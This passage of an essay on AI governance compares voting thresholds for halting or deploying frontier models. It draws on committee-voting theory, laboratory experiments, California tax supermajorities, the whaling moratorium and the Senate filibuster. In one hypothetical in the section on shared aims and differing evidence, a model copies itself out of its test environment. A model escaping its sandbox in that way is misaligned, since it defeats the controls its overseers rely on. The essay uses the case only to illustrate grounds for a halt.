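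Rae makes another exception, which matters for treaties, for groups in which any member's departure would destroy the benefits for the rest. Consensus in these groups is self-enforcing. His examples include cartels and alliances between countries of roughly equal strength. A halt agreed between the United States and China would probably be such a group, since neither could gain much from outvoting a partner who would then leave. The argument works less well for a board of nine. The others could carry on if a country without AI companies left, but the board would lose much of its purpose if the United States left. The strongest members of such a board have a veto in practice whatever the charter provides, so a formal veto makes more difference to the weak ones.

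Buchanan replies that reform can only begin from the existing rules, because there are no others. "We start from here", he insists in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He denies that he is defending those rules, and says that almost anyone would prefer some alternative. He asks how people who benefit from the present arrangement might agree to change it.

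He answers with an example of two people, A and B. If they fought over everything, A would end up with 10 units and B with 2. They agree not to fight, which leaves A with 15 and B with 7. Years later, A comes to believe that B has grown stronger and that a fight would now leave each of them with 6. A may then accept a new division of 13 for A and 9 for B, giving up 2 units to make the agreement more secure. A country that leads in AI but expects its rivals to catch up might accept shared limits for the same reason. A country that expects its lead to grow has no such motive, and under a unanimity rule it can wait.

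The terms of such a deal would also reflect the parties' power. Pierre Lemieux, discussing the book for Econlib in 2018, notes that people who are better at taking than producing may have to be bought off before they consent. The American majority in Forethought's plan is partly such a concession.

Buchanan is right that an AI agreement has to start from the chips, companies and models that exist. But it doesn't follow that moving away from them should take nine votes, or seven, since a simple majority rule would start from the same place. Buchanan's account also suggests a limit on how long a veto can preserve an unpopular arrangement. He expects people to comply with inherited rules if the terms are within the range they could expect from a new negotiation. As the terms move further outside that range, the community has to spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. If most governments came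 to want to resume training, a halt that three governments could formally keep in place would become steadily harder to enforce.

In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, the law professor Posner replies to the claim that supermajority rules fail to treat people as equals. He observes that nearly all clubs, companies and charities use such rules, although their members come together voluntarily. Members choose the rules to keep their organisations stable and to stop a temporary majority from taking what belongs to a minority. It would be odd for so many people to choose these rules if they insulted the members' dignity.

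This is good evidence that reasonable people can accept an unequal threshold, but it is more persuasive about governments, which can refuse to sign a treaty, than about their citizens, who can't opt out of the effects of AI models that others release. Rae's arithmetic shows how much the two kinds of consent can differ. If each of a thousand people has an independent 1 percent chance of being harmed by a policy, the chance that it harms nobody is about 1 in 23,000. For nine people, that chance is 91 percent. Nine governments might all agree to a policy that many of the people they represent would have refused.

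Posner's examples from clubs and companies also concern stability, so they mainly support rules that make change difficult. They give little support to a rule that would let three governments interrupt a run already under way, because such a rule would be designed to disrupt.

Schwartzberg accepts some protection for existing arrangements, so that people can plan their lives. She would provide it through repeated majority votes, for example by having a legislature approve a constitutional amendment twice, some time apart, before ratification. Posner objects that this also favours the status quo, unless preferences stay the same between the votes. He is right, but the bias differs from that of a high threshold. If an AI board required two majority votes three months apart, a majority of five that still wanted to deploy a model at the second vote could do so. With a threshold of seven, those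 five would remain blocked until two other members changed their minds.

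## Committee models and voting experiments on blocking minorities

Five members who are two votes short of a release can also try to win those votes by changing the proposal. They might offer to release the model only to hospitals, or only after another six months of tests. When members can make new proposals, the threshold also affects whose support is worth seeking and, if members look ahead, which offers they are willing to accept.

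### Three groups and a rising threshold

McGann illustrates the first effect with eight voters in three groups, two with three members and one with two. Each group has its own ideal outcome, the three ideals form a triangle, and voters prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal. The example is abstract, but the groups could be governments that all accept a model's release and disagree about who may use it and who gets the revenue.

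Simple majority takes five votes, so any two groups can pass a proposal together, and the group of two has as much bargaining power as either larger group. If the threshold rises to six, a proposal needs both larger groups but not the third. The larger groups will settle somewhere between their own ideals, and the group of two has no influence over where. At seven votes, every proposal needs support from all three groups. If the policy in force at the start lies inside the triangle, it then stays in force, because any change would move at least one group further from its ideal.

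The same thing can happen on a nine-member board. Suppose its members vote in groups of four, three and two. Under simple majority, any two groups can pass a proposal. If deployment takes seven votes and a halt takes three, the groups of four and three can release a model together, and either can halt it alone. The group of two can't change either outcome, so a rule meant to protect minorities would leave the smallest one with less power than it has under simple majority.

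Higher thresholds also favour minorities that agree among themselves. In another of McGann's examples, two of five voters want similar things, while the other three have scattered views. When the threshold rises from three votes to four, the two can block together and gain influence at the expense of the other three.

These predictions rely on the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition with enough votes wants to replace. Experiments give it mixed support. In Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), the core predicted the decisions of laboratory committees better than rival theories. Sauermann's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reused two of those set-ups but had committees with fixed preferences decide repeatedly, and their decisions drifted away from the core. The predictions may therefore be less reliable for a standing board that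 votes every few months.

### Does simple majority protect the worst-off minority?

McGann argues that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do, contrary to the usual defence of supermajorities. Suppose a member has to choose a voting rule without knowing what she will want or what the status quo will be, and she wants to make her worst possible outcome as mild as she can. The worst case is a terrible outcome that she cannot find enough allies to overturn.

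A committee member who wants to overturn an outcome needs enough others to agree on a replacement, and raising the threshold never makes them easier to find. If she and six others can agree on a replacement, then she and five of those six can too, so she could overturn with six votes anything she could overturn with seven. As the threshold rises, the set of outcomes she could be stuck with never shrinks, so the worst of them never improves. She should therefore want the lowest workable threshold, which is simple majority, because below it one group could vote to replace A with B and another could vote to replace B with A.

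McGann adds that unstable majorities are good for minorities. A party outside the winning coalition can tempt some of the coalition's members away with a better offer, so the coalition has a reason to treat outsiders well before that happens. A minority that cares intensely about one issue can also trade its votes on other issues for support on that one.

The argument assumes that every change needs the same number of votes, which isn't true of a direction-dependent threshold. If three votes can halt a deployed model, a member who most fears being stuck with it needs only two allies, compared with four under simple majority, so the unequal rule protects her better by McGann's own test. A member who most fears a permanent halt is worse off, because she needs six allies instead of four. The result of the test therefore depends on which of the two outcomes is worse, as the argument from stakes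 did.

It also assumes that a later coalition can undo what an earlier one did. A later coalition can revise a licence fee, but it can't recall a model's weights once anyone can download them. If the only question is whether to halt or deploy, a losing minority also has little to trade. McGann concedes that simple majority gives an unsatisfactory result when a group votes on a single issue that the minority cares about far more than the majority does.

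Another part of the argument seems stronger for AI than for most subjects. A supermajority rule makes the text of a law hard to change, but the effects of that text can still change with technology, as those of the computing limits in MIRI's treaty would. Whoever interprets the text also gains power if overruling them takes many votes. McGann thinks the European Commission benefits from this, since member governments struggle to assemble the votes to reverse its rulings. An AI board that needed seven votes to correct its secretariat would leave the secretariat largely free to decide what counted as a frontier training run.

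### Keeping a halt that everyone thinks too strict

Members who look ahead may block even a change they would like. McGann takes an example from Laing and Slotznick in which a committee of five needs four votes to change the status quo. There are alternatives that four members prefer, but two members like the status quo better than any outcome in the core, where the committee might end up after further votes. Two votes are enough to block, so these two may reject the first change for fear of later ones. According to McGann, Laing and Slotznick confirmed in a 1987 experiment that this happens.

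In an AI version of the example, a nine-member board has halted all training and needs seven votes to change anything. Six members want to resume in full. The other three, A, B and C, are cautious, but even they would rather allow small monitored runs than keep the complete halt. So all nine prefer small runs to the halt.

If they allow the small runs, the six can next propose larger runs, all hosted in C's country. C likes the investment and supplies the seventh vote. The six then propose larger runs everywhere. A dislikes large runs, but if they are happening anyway it would rather host some, so it supplies the seventh vote. A, B and C all consider this outcome worse than the original halt. If they expect it, they will vote against the small runs.

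Their fear depends on how far they trust one another. If C foresaw the third vote, it would refuse the second proposal, and if A and B could count on that refusal, the small runs would be safe. The halt stays in place because none of the three can be sure the others will hold firm. Real governments would have more reason to worry than these three, since resuming even small runs would create companies and jobs that might change what a government wants.

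A rule that lets three votes restore the halt at any time would reduce this fear. A, B and C could allow the small runs, see what followed, and restore the halt if they ended up with large runs everywhere. Under a rule that protects the status quo, restoring it would take seven votes. Making a halt easy to restore could therefore make cautious members more willing to lift it, although restoring it could not undo any training done in the meantime.

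### When members share an aim but see different evidence

The voting models so far treat votes as expressions of interest. But members of an AI board might all want to release safe systems and hold back dangerous ones, and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) studied this situation with groups of nine in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*. They ran 48 sessions of 18 students each at the University of Bonn.

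In each of 50 rounds, a computer chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability and showed each participant one ball from it. The group then voted on the jar's colour. Everyone earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Red was the status quo, so a blue jar can stand for a model that is safe to release.

Bouton and colleagues compared simple majority, unanimity, and simple majority with a veto. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it. Under the veto rule, participants could vote blue, vote red or veto, and blue won if it had more votes than red and nobody vetoed. They also tested a relabelled version of the veto rule.

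In the first setting, 70 percent of the balls matched the jar's colour, so a single ball was weak evidence. In the second, 99 percent of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but only 30 percent of those in the red jar were red, so a single red ball was strong evidence for the red jar. Even if the other eight members saw blue, the probability that the jar was red was about 65 percent. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second half of the sessions and the expected share if everyone votes for the colour they saw. The last row applies the same calculation to a rule that Bouton and colleagues did not test, requiring seven votes for blue.

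| Rule | Weak evidence: observed | Weak evidence: expected | Strong red evidence: observed | Strong red evidence: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 45.1% |
| Unanimity for blue | 38.3% | 48.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Simple majority with a veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 45.1% |
| Seven votes for blue | – | 27.1% | – | 23.1% |

Unanimity did badly in the first setting because participants could not express a doubt without blocking the group. Under that rule, those who saw a red ball blocked 47 percent of the time and otherwise voted blue against their own evidence. Under the veto rule, they could vote red without blocking the group, and they vetoed only 2 percent of the time. In the second setting, simple majority did worst because eight members who had seen nothing alarming could outvote the one who had. The veto rule and unanimity did about equally well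 there.

The number of votes needed to stop a release should therefore depend partly on the basis for a member's objection. If one inspector has watched a model copy itself out of its test environment, it matters little that eight others saw nothing, but when nine experts each have a hunch about an ambiguous result, one hunch should not decide the outcome. A veto that members may choose not to use can suit both cases. It worked in the experiment because everyone earned more when the group was right. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, a theoretical paper by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), shows that majority rules with a veto beat the usual forms of unanimity. This remains true if some members want the status quo for private reasons, but one such member on an AI board could veto every release, which would not be possible under simple majority.

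Requiring seven votes for blue would be hard to justify in the first setting. If six members see blue balls and three see red, the odds that the jar is blue are (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1. Holding a model back at 6–3 would make sense only if a wrongful release were about 13 times as bad as a wrongful halt. When votes express members' own gains and losses, seven votes can be the best threshold at a ratio of only two. The ratios differ because in the first setting the six votes are also evidence that the model is safe. That evidence would be weaker if all six members had relied on the same flawed test, which is a fair reason for an AI board to require more than six votes.

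Participants in the experiment were also paid the same for both kinds of mistake and could not talk to each other. Bouton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Goeree and Yariv in which discussion before the vote made the choice of rule matter much less. Members of AI boards would certainly talk, though those who disagreed about how bad each mistake would be might not share everything they knew.

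### When members bargain over shares

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, studied a purer conflict of interest. They put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and had each group divide £20 under either simple majority or unanimity. If a proposal failed, the money shrank by a tenth and the group tried again.

Under simple majority, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people agree less often than two, but individuals were also more likely to reject offers of 31 percent or less under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that someone who rejects an offer under simple majority risks getting nothing next time, whereas someone with a veto does not.

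The veto also protected members from being left with nothing. In the last ten of the 15 periods, more than three quarters of proposals under simple majority gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30 percent.

McGann argues that simple majority encourages inclusion because an excluded member can break up the winning coalition. Miller and Vanberg's result appears to contradict this, but their game ended as soon as a proposal passed, so the excluded member never had that chance. Releasing a model's weights resembles their game because the first agreement is final. A yearly negotiation over training limits would be closer to what McGann has in mind.

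Giving only one member a veto has a different effect. In Kagel, Sung and Winter's *Veto power in committees*, committees with a single veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than the veto player. Forethought's plan would make the United States the only veto player on deployment, so the result suggests the allies would make most of the concessions.

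Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, found that groups using simple majority were faster than groups using unanimity to move away from outcomes that could be improved for some members without harming others. They were also no more likely to return to such outcomes, which unanimity should at least prevent groups from settling for. A veto may block bad changes, but these results show that it can also delay improvements that harm no one.

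### People who choose their own threshold

In other experiments, participants choose the rule themselves. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (2017), Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues asked 130 people in Nuremberg how many votes a project should need to pass in a group of five. They knew the possible gains and losses but not yet which they would get. In one case, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining €1.50 and a one-third chance of losing €4. Two losers would together lose more than three winners gained, so the best threshold was four votes.

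Across 21 such cases, people moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When one vote should have been enough to approve the project, they required 2.3 on average, and when all five should have been required, they required 3.9. Nearly a fifth of choices in these extreme cases protected the wrong side. The 2017 paper described this as a bias towards balanced rules. In a later version, *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2023), Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues report no significant bias towards simple majority or the status quo. They calculate that the chosen rules would secure 63 percent of the possible gains, more than simple majority would.

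One of the mistakes could easily recur in AI policy. When gains and losses were both €2.50, simple majority was the best rule, however likely a loss was. Yet people asked for an average threshold of 2.4 votes when losses were unlikely and 3.7 when they were likely. They seem to have overlooked that if more members expect to lose, more will vote against the project anyway. If members can recognise a dangerous model when they vote, it is the same mistake to want a higher threshold for deployment because most models will probably be dangerous.

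Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, also varied the cost of reaching agreement. In each of nine rounds, seventeen groups of five chose a threshold and then used it to pick a point on a grid. Members lost money for every step between the chosen point and their own ideal, and the group paid for each vote the proposer collected. Members asked for 2.2 votes on average when votes were expensive and distance was cheap, and 3.7 when the reverse was true, but no group ever chose unanimity.

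This fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory that people want more consent when a bad decision would hurt them more. It is weaker support for a rule that makes halting easy, because groups that failed to agree earned nothing, so every member wanted some decision. On an AI board, some members may want the board to fail to agree.

### From students to governments

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of a voting rule by changing only the rule and keeping the payoffs the same, which is rarely possible in real institutions. The tougher bargaining under unanimity, for example, probably reflects an incentive that governments would also face.

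The sizes of the effects are much harder to transfer to governments. Miller and Vanberg's participants could bargain only by rejecting offers, and they changed partners every period. Governments can threaten, lobby and make side deals, and they remember who blocked them last time. Engelmann and colleagues told participants exactly what they might win or lose, while governments would dispute the equivalent figures.

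Participants in the jar experiment also learned the true colour after every round, so they could see when they had been too cautious. An AI board would often find out if it had released a dangerous model, but it might never learn that a model it held back was safe, so its members could keep an overly strict threshold for years without seeing evidence against it.

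## What unequal thresholds did in state taxation, whaling and the US Senate

Some legislatures and treaty bodies have used high voting thresholds for decades, long enough to check whether a minority kept an outcome in place after most members had turned against it.

### Two thirds to raise a tax, half to cut it

In 1978 California voters passed Proposition 13, which capped property taxes and required two thirds of each house of the legislature to raise state taxes. That means 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 assembly members, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group. Cutting a tax still takes a simple majority, or 21 senators and 41 assembly members. Like a rule requiring seven votes to deploy and five to halt, these thresholds can leave neither side with enough votes. If 24 senators want higher taxes and 16 want lower ones, taxes stay as they are.

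This makes a tax cut easier to pass than to reverse. If the assembly agrees, 21 senators can create a tax break, and 14 can later prevent its repeal. *Article XIII A* of the California Constitution requires a two-thirds vote for a change in state law that makes "any taxpayer" pay a higher tax, so a reform that cut taxes for nearly everyone but raised them for one industry would need 27 senators.

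Simple comparisons between states suggest that supermajority rules for raising taxes make little difference to tax levels. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the rules, reports in *State Supermajority Rules to Raise Revenues* that the sixteen states with them tax at similar levels to the rest. Jordan and Hoffman, in *The Revenue Impact of State Legislative Supermajority Voting Requirements*, compared 49 states in 2006 and found that the rules had no significant effect on revenue per person, the sales tax rate or revenue growth since 2000. They suggest that legislators already have to bargain with so many people to raise a tax that a higher threshold adds little. But with only one observation per state, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

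These comparisons also ignore why some states have the rule and others don't. If voters who dislike taxes adopt it, their states would have had low taxes anyway, and a comparison would overstate the rule's effect. *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases* (Knight, 2000) argues that comparisons understate the effect. In Knight's model, legislatures controlled by a pro-tax party adopt the rule to limit that party's control of the agenda, so states inclined to high taxes are more likely to have it.

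Knight tries to remove the bias in two ways. The first controls for lasting differences between states, so the estimate depends on how a state's taxes change when its rule does. The second uses the difficulty of amending each state's constitution. States with easily amended constitutions should be more likely to have the rule whatever their voters think about taxes, so if they also have lower taxes, the rule is a plausible cause. Knight concludes that the rules significantly reduced taxes. The second method fails if an easily amended constitution lowers taxes in some other way, which it might, since voters can also use amendments to cap spending.

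*The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California* (Lee, 2014) used a weighted mix of other states to estimate what California's taxes would have been without its two-thirds rule for tax increases. It found that from 1979 to 2008 the rule reduced state taxes other than property tax by an average of $1.44 per $100 of personal income, or about a fifth of the total tax burden. The effect appeared at once and weakened over time. The two-thirds rule may not account for the whole reduction, because Proposition 13, which created the rule, also capped property taxes, and its success showed legislators how angry taxpayers were.

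Lee (2021), *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, found the same fading across the country. In data from 47 states between 1960 and 2008, summarized in Lee (2019), the tax burden fell after a state adopted the rule, but after about twelve years it slowly returned to its original level. The timing depends on when each rule began, which can be unclear. Lee's list dates Florida's rule to 1994, while Jordan and Hoffman date it to 1971, apparently because they count different provisions.

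One explanation for the fading is that legislatures switched from taxes to fees. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2018), which advises California's legislature on the budget, a simple majority of each house can raise a fee there. Voters responded in 2010 by passing Proposition 26, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2012) describes as broadening the definition of a tax. But Lee found no evidence that supermajority rules caused the switch. All fifty states came to rely more on fees over about half a century, whether or not they had the rule. The evidence on borrowing is thinner. Jordan and Hoffman review studies of tax and spending limits in general, and the findings are mixed on whether the limits push states into debt.

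Even if fees don't explain the fading, an AI board could face disputes like the one over what counts as a tax. If releasing a model took seven votes and a "research preview" took five, developers would ask for previews.

An effect that fades after a decade or so is fairly weak entrenchment. A simple majority of California voters can also bypass the legislature and raise a state tax by ballot initiative. In November 2026, voters approved a tax on high incomes and rejected one on billionaires' assets, as LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports.

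Voters could repeal the two-thirds rule in the same way. In 2004 they voted nearly two to one against Proposition 56, which would have weakened the rule by letting 22 senators and 44 assembly members pass some tax increases. But they have also refused to extend the rule. Yu (2026), in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*, reports that they rejected Proposition 43, which would have required two thirds of voters to approve any local tax for a specific service, such as fire prevention. Such a tax still needs two thirds of the vote if officials propose it, but only a simple majority if citizens propose it by collecting enough signatures.

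The two-thirds rule therefore binds legislators but not voters, who seem to have wanted it. No electorate could overrule a blocking minority on an international AI board, so the mild effects of these tax rules may be a poor guide to what the same thresholds would do there.

### A halt that takes three quarters to start and to end

Commercial whaling is a closer comparison because governments agreed to stop an industry. *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018), a report by IISD, an institute that covers environmental negotiations, explains that amending the commission's binding rules, called the Schedule, takes three quarters of the votes. A nonbinding resolution takes a simple majority, and abstentions don't count in either case. On a nine-member board with no abstentions, a three-quarters rule would require seven votes either to start a halt or to end it.

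At first this threshold protected whaling. In 1980 a proposal to ban the hunting of sperm whales failed despite winning 14 votes to 6. Canada was the only non-whaling country to vote against it, and NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* noted that the ban would have passed with Canada's support.

Two years later the commission voted 25 to 7 to stop all commercial whaling from 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight members had whaling industries, and all of them except Spain voted against the ban. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast for or against, so it passed with one to spare.

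From then on, the same threshold protected the halt. Whaling countries needed three quarters of the votes to resume whaling, so just over a quarter could stop them. The voting rule had not changed, and it had never mentioned either outcome. The table shows how four votes on binding proposals would have gone under a simple majority.

| Year | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Share in favour | Result | Under simple majority |
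|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban sperm whaling | 14–6–4 | 70% | Failed | Would have passed |
| 1982 | Stop all commercial whaling | 25–7–5 | 78% | Passed | Would have passed |
| 2018 | Allow some commercial whaling | 27–41–2 | 40% | Failed | Would have failed |
| 2024 | Create a South Atlantic sanctuary | 40–14–3 | 74% | Failed | Would have passed |

The high threshold decided two of the four votes, both times defeating a measure to protect whales. The Maritime Executive's *IWC member states block plans to restart commercial whaling* notes that the sanctuary has come up at almost every meeting since 1999. In 2024 it would have passed if one opponent had abstained. It failed again in 2026, according to *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* in the German newspaper taz.

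Japan's 2018 proposal would have allowed some whaling and lowered the threshold for Schedule amendments to a simple majority, according to IISD. The tally in IISD's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018) shows that the proposal would have failed under that rule too. A day earlier, members had reaffirmed the moratorium by 40 votes to 27. The moratorium therefore continued in 2018 because most voting members supported it.

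The best evidence of entrenchment comes from 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the moratorium temporary and said sustainable whaling was possible. IISD pointed out that whaling countries would still need 75 percent of the vote to lift the ban, which would have meant 49 votes at that meeting.

It is not very strong evidence. The declaration was nonbinding, so some of the 33 might not have voted for actual catches. The Independent also attributed the result to Japan's ten-year campaign to win the votes of small African and Caribbean countries with foreign aid. Three states had joined that year to vote with Japan. Any country that accepts the commission's treaty can join, so a one-vote majority may reflect recruitment more than governments' views on whaling. A high threshold makes recruitment less effective, which would be useful to an AI body that let any country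 join.

Members also disagreed about the terms for ending the moratorium. In 1994 the commission endorsed a scientific method for setting safe catch limits in case it lifted the moratorium. It would not use the method until members agreed on an inspection system, and in 2007 it recognised that those talks had reached an impasse. Members who opposed all whaling had little reason to reach an agreement. Governments that paused AI training until they had reliable safety tests could likewise agree on the tests and then argue for years about inspection. Which side the delay helped would depend on which side needed the votes. If the pause expired unless governments renewed it, delay would help those who wanted to resume training.

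Countries that lost the whaling vote could also avoid the moratorium. The treaty lets governments opt out of a new rule by objecting to it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all did so. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept hunting under an exemption for research. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a belated objection, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

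Japan left the commission in 2019, the year after its defeat. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) reports that Japan ended its Antarctic hunt, which the International Court of Justice had ruled against in 2014, but still hunts in its own waters. The commission cannot enforce its rules even against members.

The whaling side also lost a vote when Japan left. In 2024 a resolution on commercial whaling passed by 37 to 12, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes in *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* that Japan could no longer take part. Antigua and Barbuda led the latest attempt to reopen the question, but its sponsors withdrew the proposal on the last day of the 2026 meeting, according to Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

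The exits did limited damage to whales, because Japan's hunt in its own waters doesn't prevent whales in the Antarctic from recovering. A country that left an AI pause could build the system the pause was meant to prevent, so the other members would have much more reason to stop it from leaving. MIRI's draft treaty would let them act during a departing member's year of notice. But if leaving is that hard, a minority's power to prolong a halt matters more, because the outvoted majority cannot leave as Japan did.

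### Which minority can block

In the US Senate, senators can hold up a bill by continuing to debate it, a tactic known as a filibuster, until enough of them vote for cloture, which ends the debate. When the Senate introduced the cloture rule in 1917, it required two thirds of those voting. Since 1975 it has required three fifths of all senators, or sixty when every seat is filled. The bill itself needs only a simple majority to pass, so the higher threshold for cloture protects whatever law is already in place.

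For decades, southern senators used the filibuster against civil rights bills. In 1922 they blocked an anti-lynching bill that the House of Representatives had passed. In 1946 senators voted 48 to 36 in favor of ending debate on a bill against job discrimination, eight votes short of the required two thirds. The Senate first ended a filibuster of a civil rights bill in June 1964, when 71 senators voted to end debate on the Civil Rights Act.

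In the Senate, the filibuster gave blocking power to a group of white senators, most of whose states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. Blocking minorities are usually defended as protection for people whom a majority might mistreat, but the people who most needed protection had almost no say in choosing these senators. A voting rule can only protect minorities that have votes, so on an AI board, a threshold of three would help a small country with a seat and two allies but not a country outside the agreement.

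One of the tax rules may have a similar history. *Supermajority requirement for raising revenues jeopardizes Arizona's economic future*, an article by the advocacy group Arizona Center for Economic Progress, traces Mississippi's three-fifths requirement to the constitutional convention of 1890, where wealthy white landowners demanded it. That convention is better known for taking the vote from most of the state's Black citizens. However, Lee dates the tax rule to 1970, as do Jordan and Hoffman, so the link between the 1890 demand and the present rule is uncertain.

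Przeworski generalises the point, arguing that the minority with most to fear from majority rule is property owners, not women or Black or Native Americans. He cites research by McGann suggesting that countries with a single chamber and no outside veto, such as Sweden, violate rights no more often than others. This evidence is useful but has the same weakness as the simple tax comparisons, because the countries that trust their majorities enough to do without such checks may be the ones where majorities already behave well.

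Defenders of the filibuster reply that it helps whichever side is in the minority, and that liberals have relied on it too. In January 2018, for example, a bill to ban most abortions after twenty weeks failed with 51 votes to 46 because it needed sixty. Defenders also argue that laws last longer when both parties have had to support them. The Civil Rights Act, which a filibuster delayed, is a good example, and a bill to repeal it would now have to overcome a filibuster too.

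The first reply is correct, and it shows that the rule doesn't always favour the same political side. It doesn't show that the benefits and harms balance out, since a filibuster always favours existing law, which included segregation for much of the period. The second reply needs to account for the harm done by waiting. More than forty years passed between the filibuster of 1922 and the act of 1964, and nobody can know how well a law passed by a bare majority in 1946 would have lasted.

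Even so, southern senators could only keep the law as it was. A rule of seven votes to deploy and three to halt would also let a minority stop a deployment already under way.

### When a lasting outcome shows entrenchment

Rules that protect existing arrangements are very common. Przeworski examined legislatures from 1788 onwards and counted two such devices: a second chamber with some influence over legislation, and someone outside the legislature, such as a president or monarch, who could block or delay a bill. At the end of the twentieth century, about 80 percent of representative institutions had at least one of them. Przeworski did not count courts, which would raise the figure. The count also appears to include weak devices, since roughly half of the outside vetoes could only delay a bill.

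So an AI board with a high threshold for change would not be unusual. But the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how often such rules preserved an outcome that most members opposed. Most laws in any country survive from one year to the next, usually because few people want to change them.

A claim of entrenchment requires evidence that a majority had moved to the other side. The Senate vote of 1946 is fairly good evidence, because 48 senators wanted to proceed and 36 stopped them. The whaling votes of 2018 suggest that a majority had not moved. Other cases are harder to judge. In 1938, two attempts to end debate on an anti-lynching bill won only 37 and 42 votes, less than half of those cast. The bill may have lacked a majority, but some senators opposed cloture on principle, whatever they thought of the bill.

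A count of failed votes also leaves out proposals that were never put to a vote. Przeworski cites research by Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh, who found that 45 percent of bills passed by the House never come to a vote in the Senate. Some of those bills had little support, while others may have had a majority but not enough votes to overcome a filibuster. Members may also vote more freely for a proposal they know will fail, which makes a blocked majority look larger than it is.

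The effect of a threshold is clearest when a body changes it and little else. In November 2013 the Senate lowered the threshold for ending debate on most nominations to a simple majority. A minority had just blocked three nominees to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the Senate confirmed all three within two months of the change. The senators and nominees were almost the same, so the old threshold had clearly kept those seats empty.

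An AI board could produce some of this evidence without changing its voting rule. The whaling commission's nonbinding resolutions show how many governments support the moratorium even when nobody has the votes to change it. If three members of a nine-member board were keeping a halt in place, the board could hold a nonbinding vote every six months on whether to resume. A majority vote to resume would not end the halt, but it would show that a minority was maintaining it, and that minority would have to explain why.

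## Reasons for making deployment harder than pausing

When three members keep a halt in place against six others, they need a better reason than their own preference. Przeworski lists three grounds for departing from neutrality: some choices may be matters of right, some answers may be correct whatever the voters want, and some errors may be worse than others. The Law & Liberty essay adds McGinnis and Rappaport's point that a high threshold can offset the influence of an organised interest.

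### Rights, knowledge and organised interests

The argument from rights would be that nobody may expose other people to grave danger without their consent. But rights usually take a decision away from voters, so if releasing a model violates someone's rights, it is hard to see why seven votes would make it acceptable when six would not. Przeworski's own example is property, which people who accept this argument would protect from simple majorities. That example favors making pausing harder, because a developer owns its chips and models. A board that relied on rights would first have to decide whose right took priority, which is much of the original dispute.

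The argument from knowledge would be strong if experts could reliably tell which models were dangerous, but then the board could follow their advice and its voting rule would hardly matter. Scher and colleagues propose strict limits for nearly the opposite reason, that nobody can yet tell in advance which models are dangerous. That uncertainty may be a good reason for caution, but the case then rests on a judgment about which error is worse.

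The people who know most about a model tend to work for the company that built it. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that those best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report what they believe. A company's assurance that its model is safe is therefore weak evidence, but a warning is strong evidence because it goes against the company's interests. A board could act on this without changing anyone's vote, by demanding outside tests whenever the developer reported good news.

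Organised interests are a better reason for an unequal rule, though mainly for one that governs companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that ignores some of the harm it does to others, or that gains more than its share when things go well. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case protection by capping how far the firm can expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The cap only restrains a firm that wants to go fast, which is fair because the firm is keener on the technology than society is. If even the firm wants to slow down, society should want that too.

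The regulator who sets the cap in this model has no such bias and weighs the benefits to society against the harms. A board would need a one-sided rule of its own only if its members shared the companies' interests. Barring those members from voting would then be a more direct remedy than raising the threshold for everyone. But a government with large AI companies would probably refuse to join a board on which it couldn't vote, and a higher threshold may be the most it would accept.

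In a criminal trial, it is easy to accept that some errors are worse than others, but when a board votes on AI, it is less clear who the defendant is. A cautious member might say it is the public, because nobody should endanger the public without proof of safety. A developer might say it is the company, because a public body wants to stop it without having proved that it did anything wrong. On the developer's reading, the presumption of innocence would make pausing harder. The comparison with trials shows that an unequal rule can be fair, but it does not show which side of an AI decision should have the advantage.

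Przeworski also mentions risk aversion, the preference for a known state of the world over an uncertain one. Members differ in how much risk they will accept, so this reason persuades mainly those who are already cautious. The argument from irreversibility doesn't depend on how members feel about risk.

### What waiting is worth

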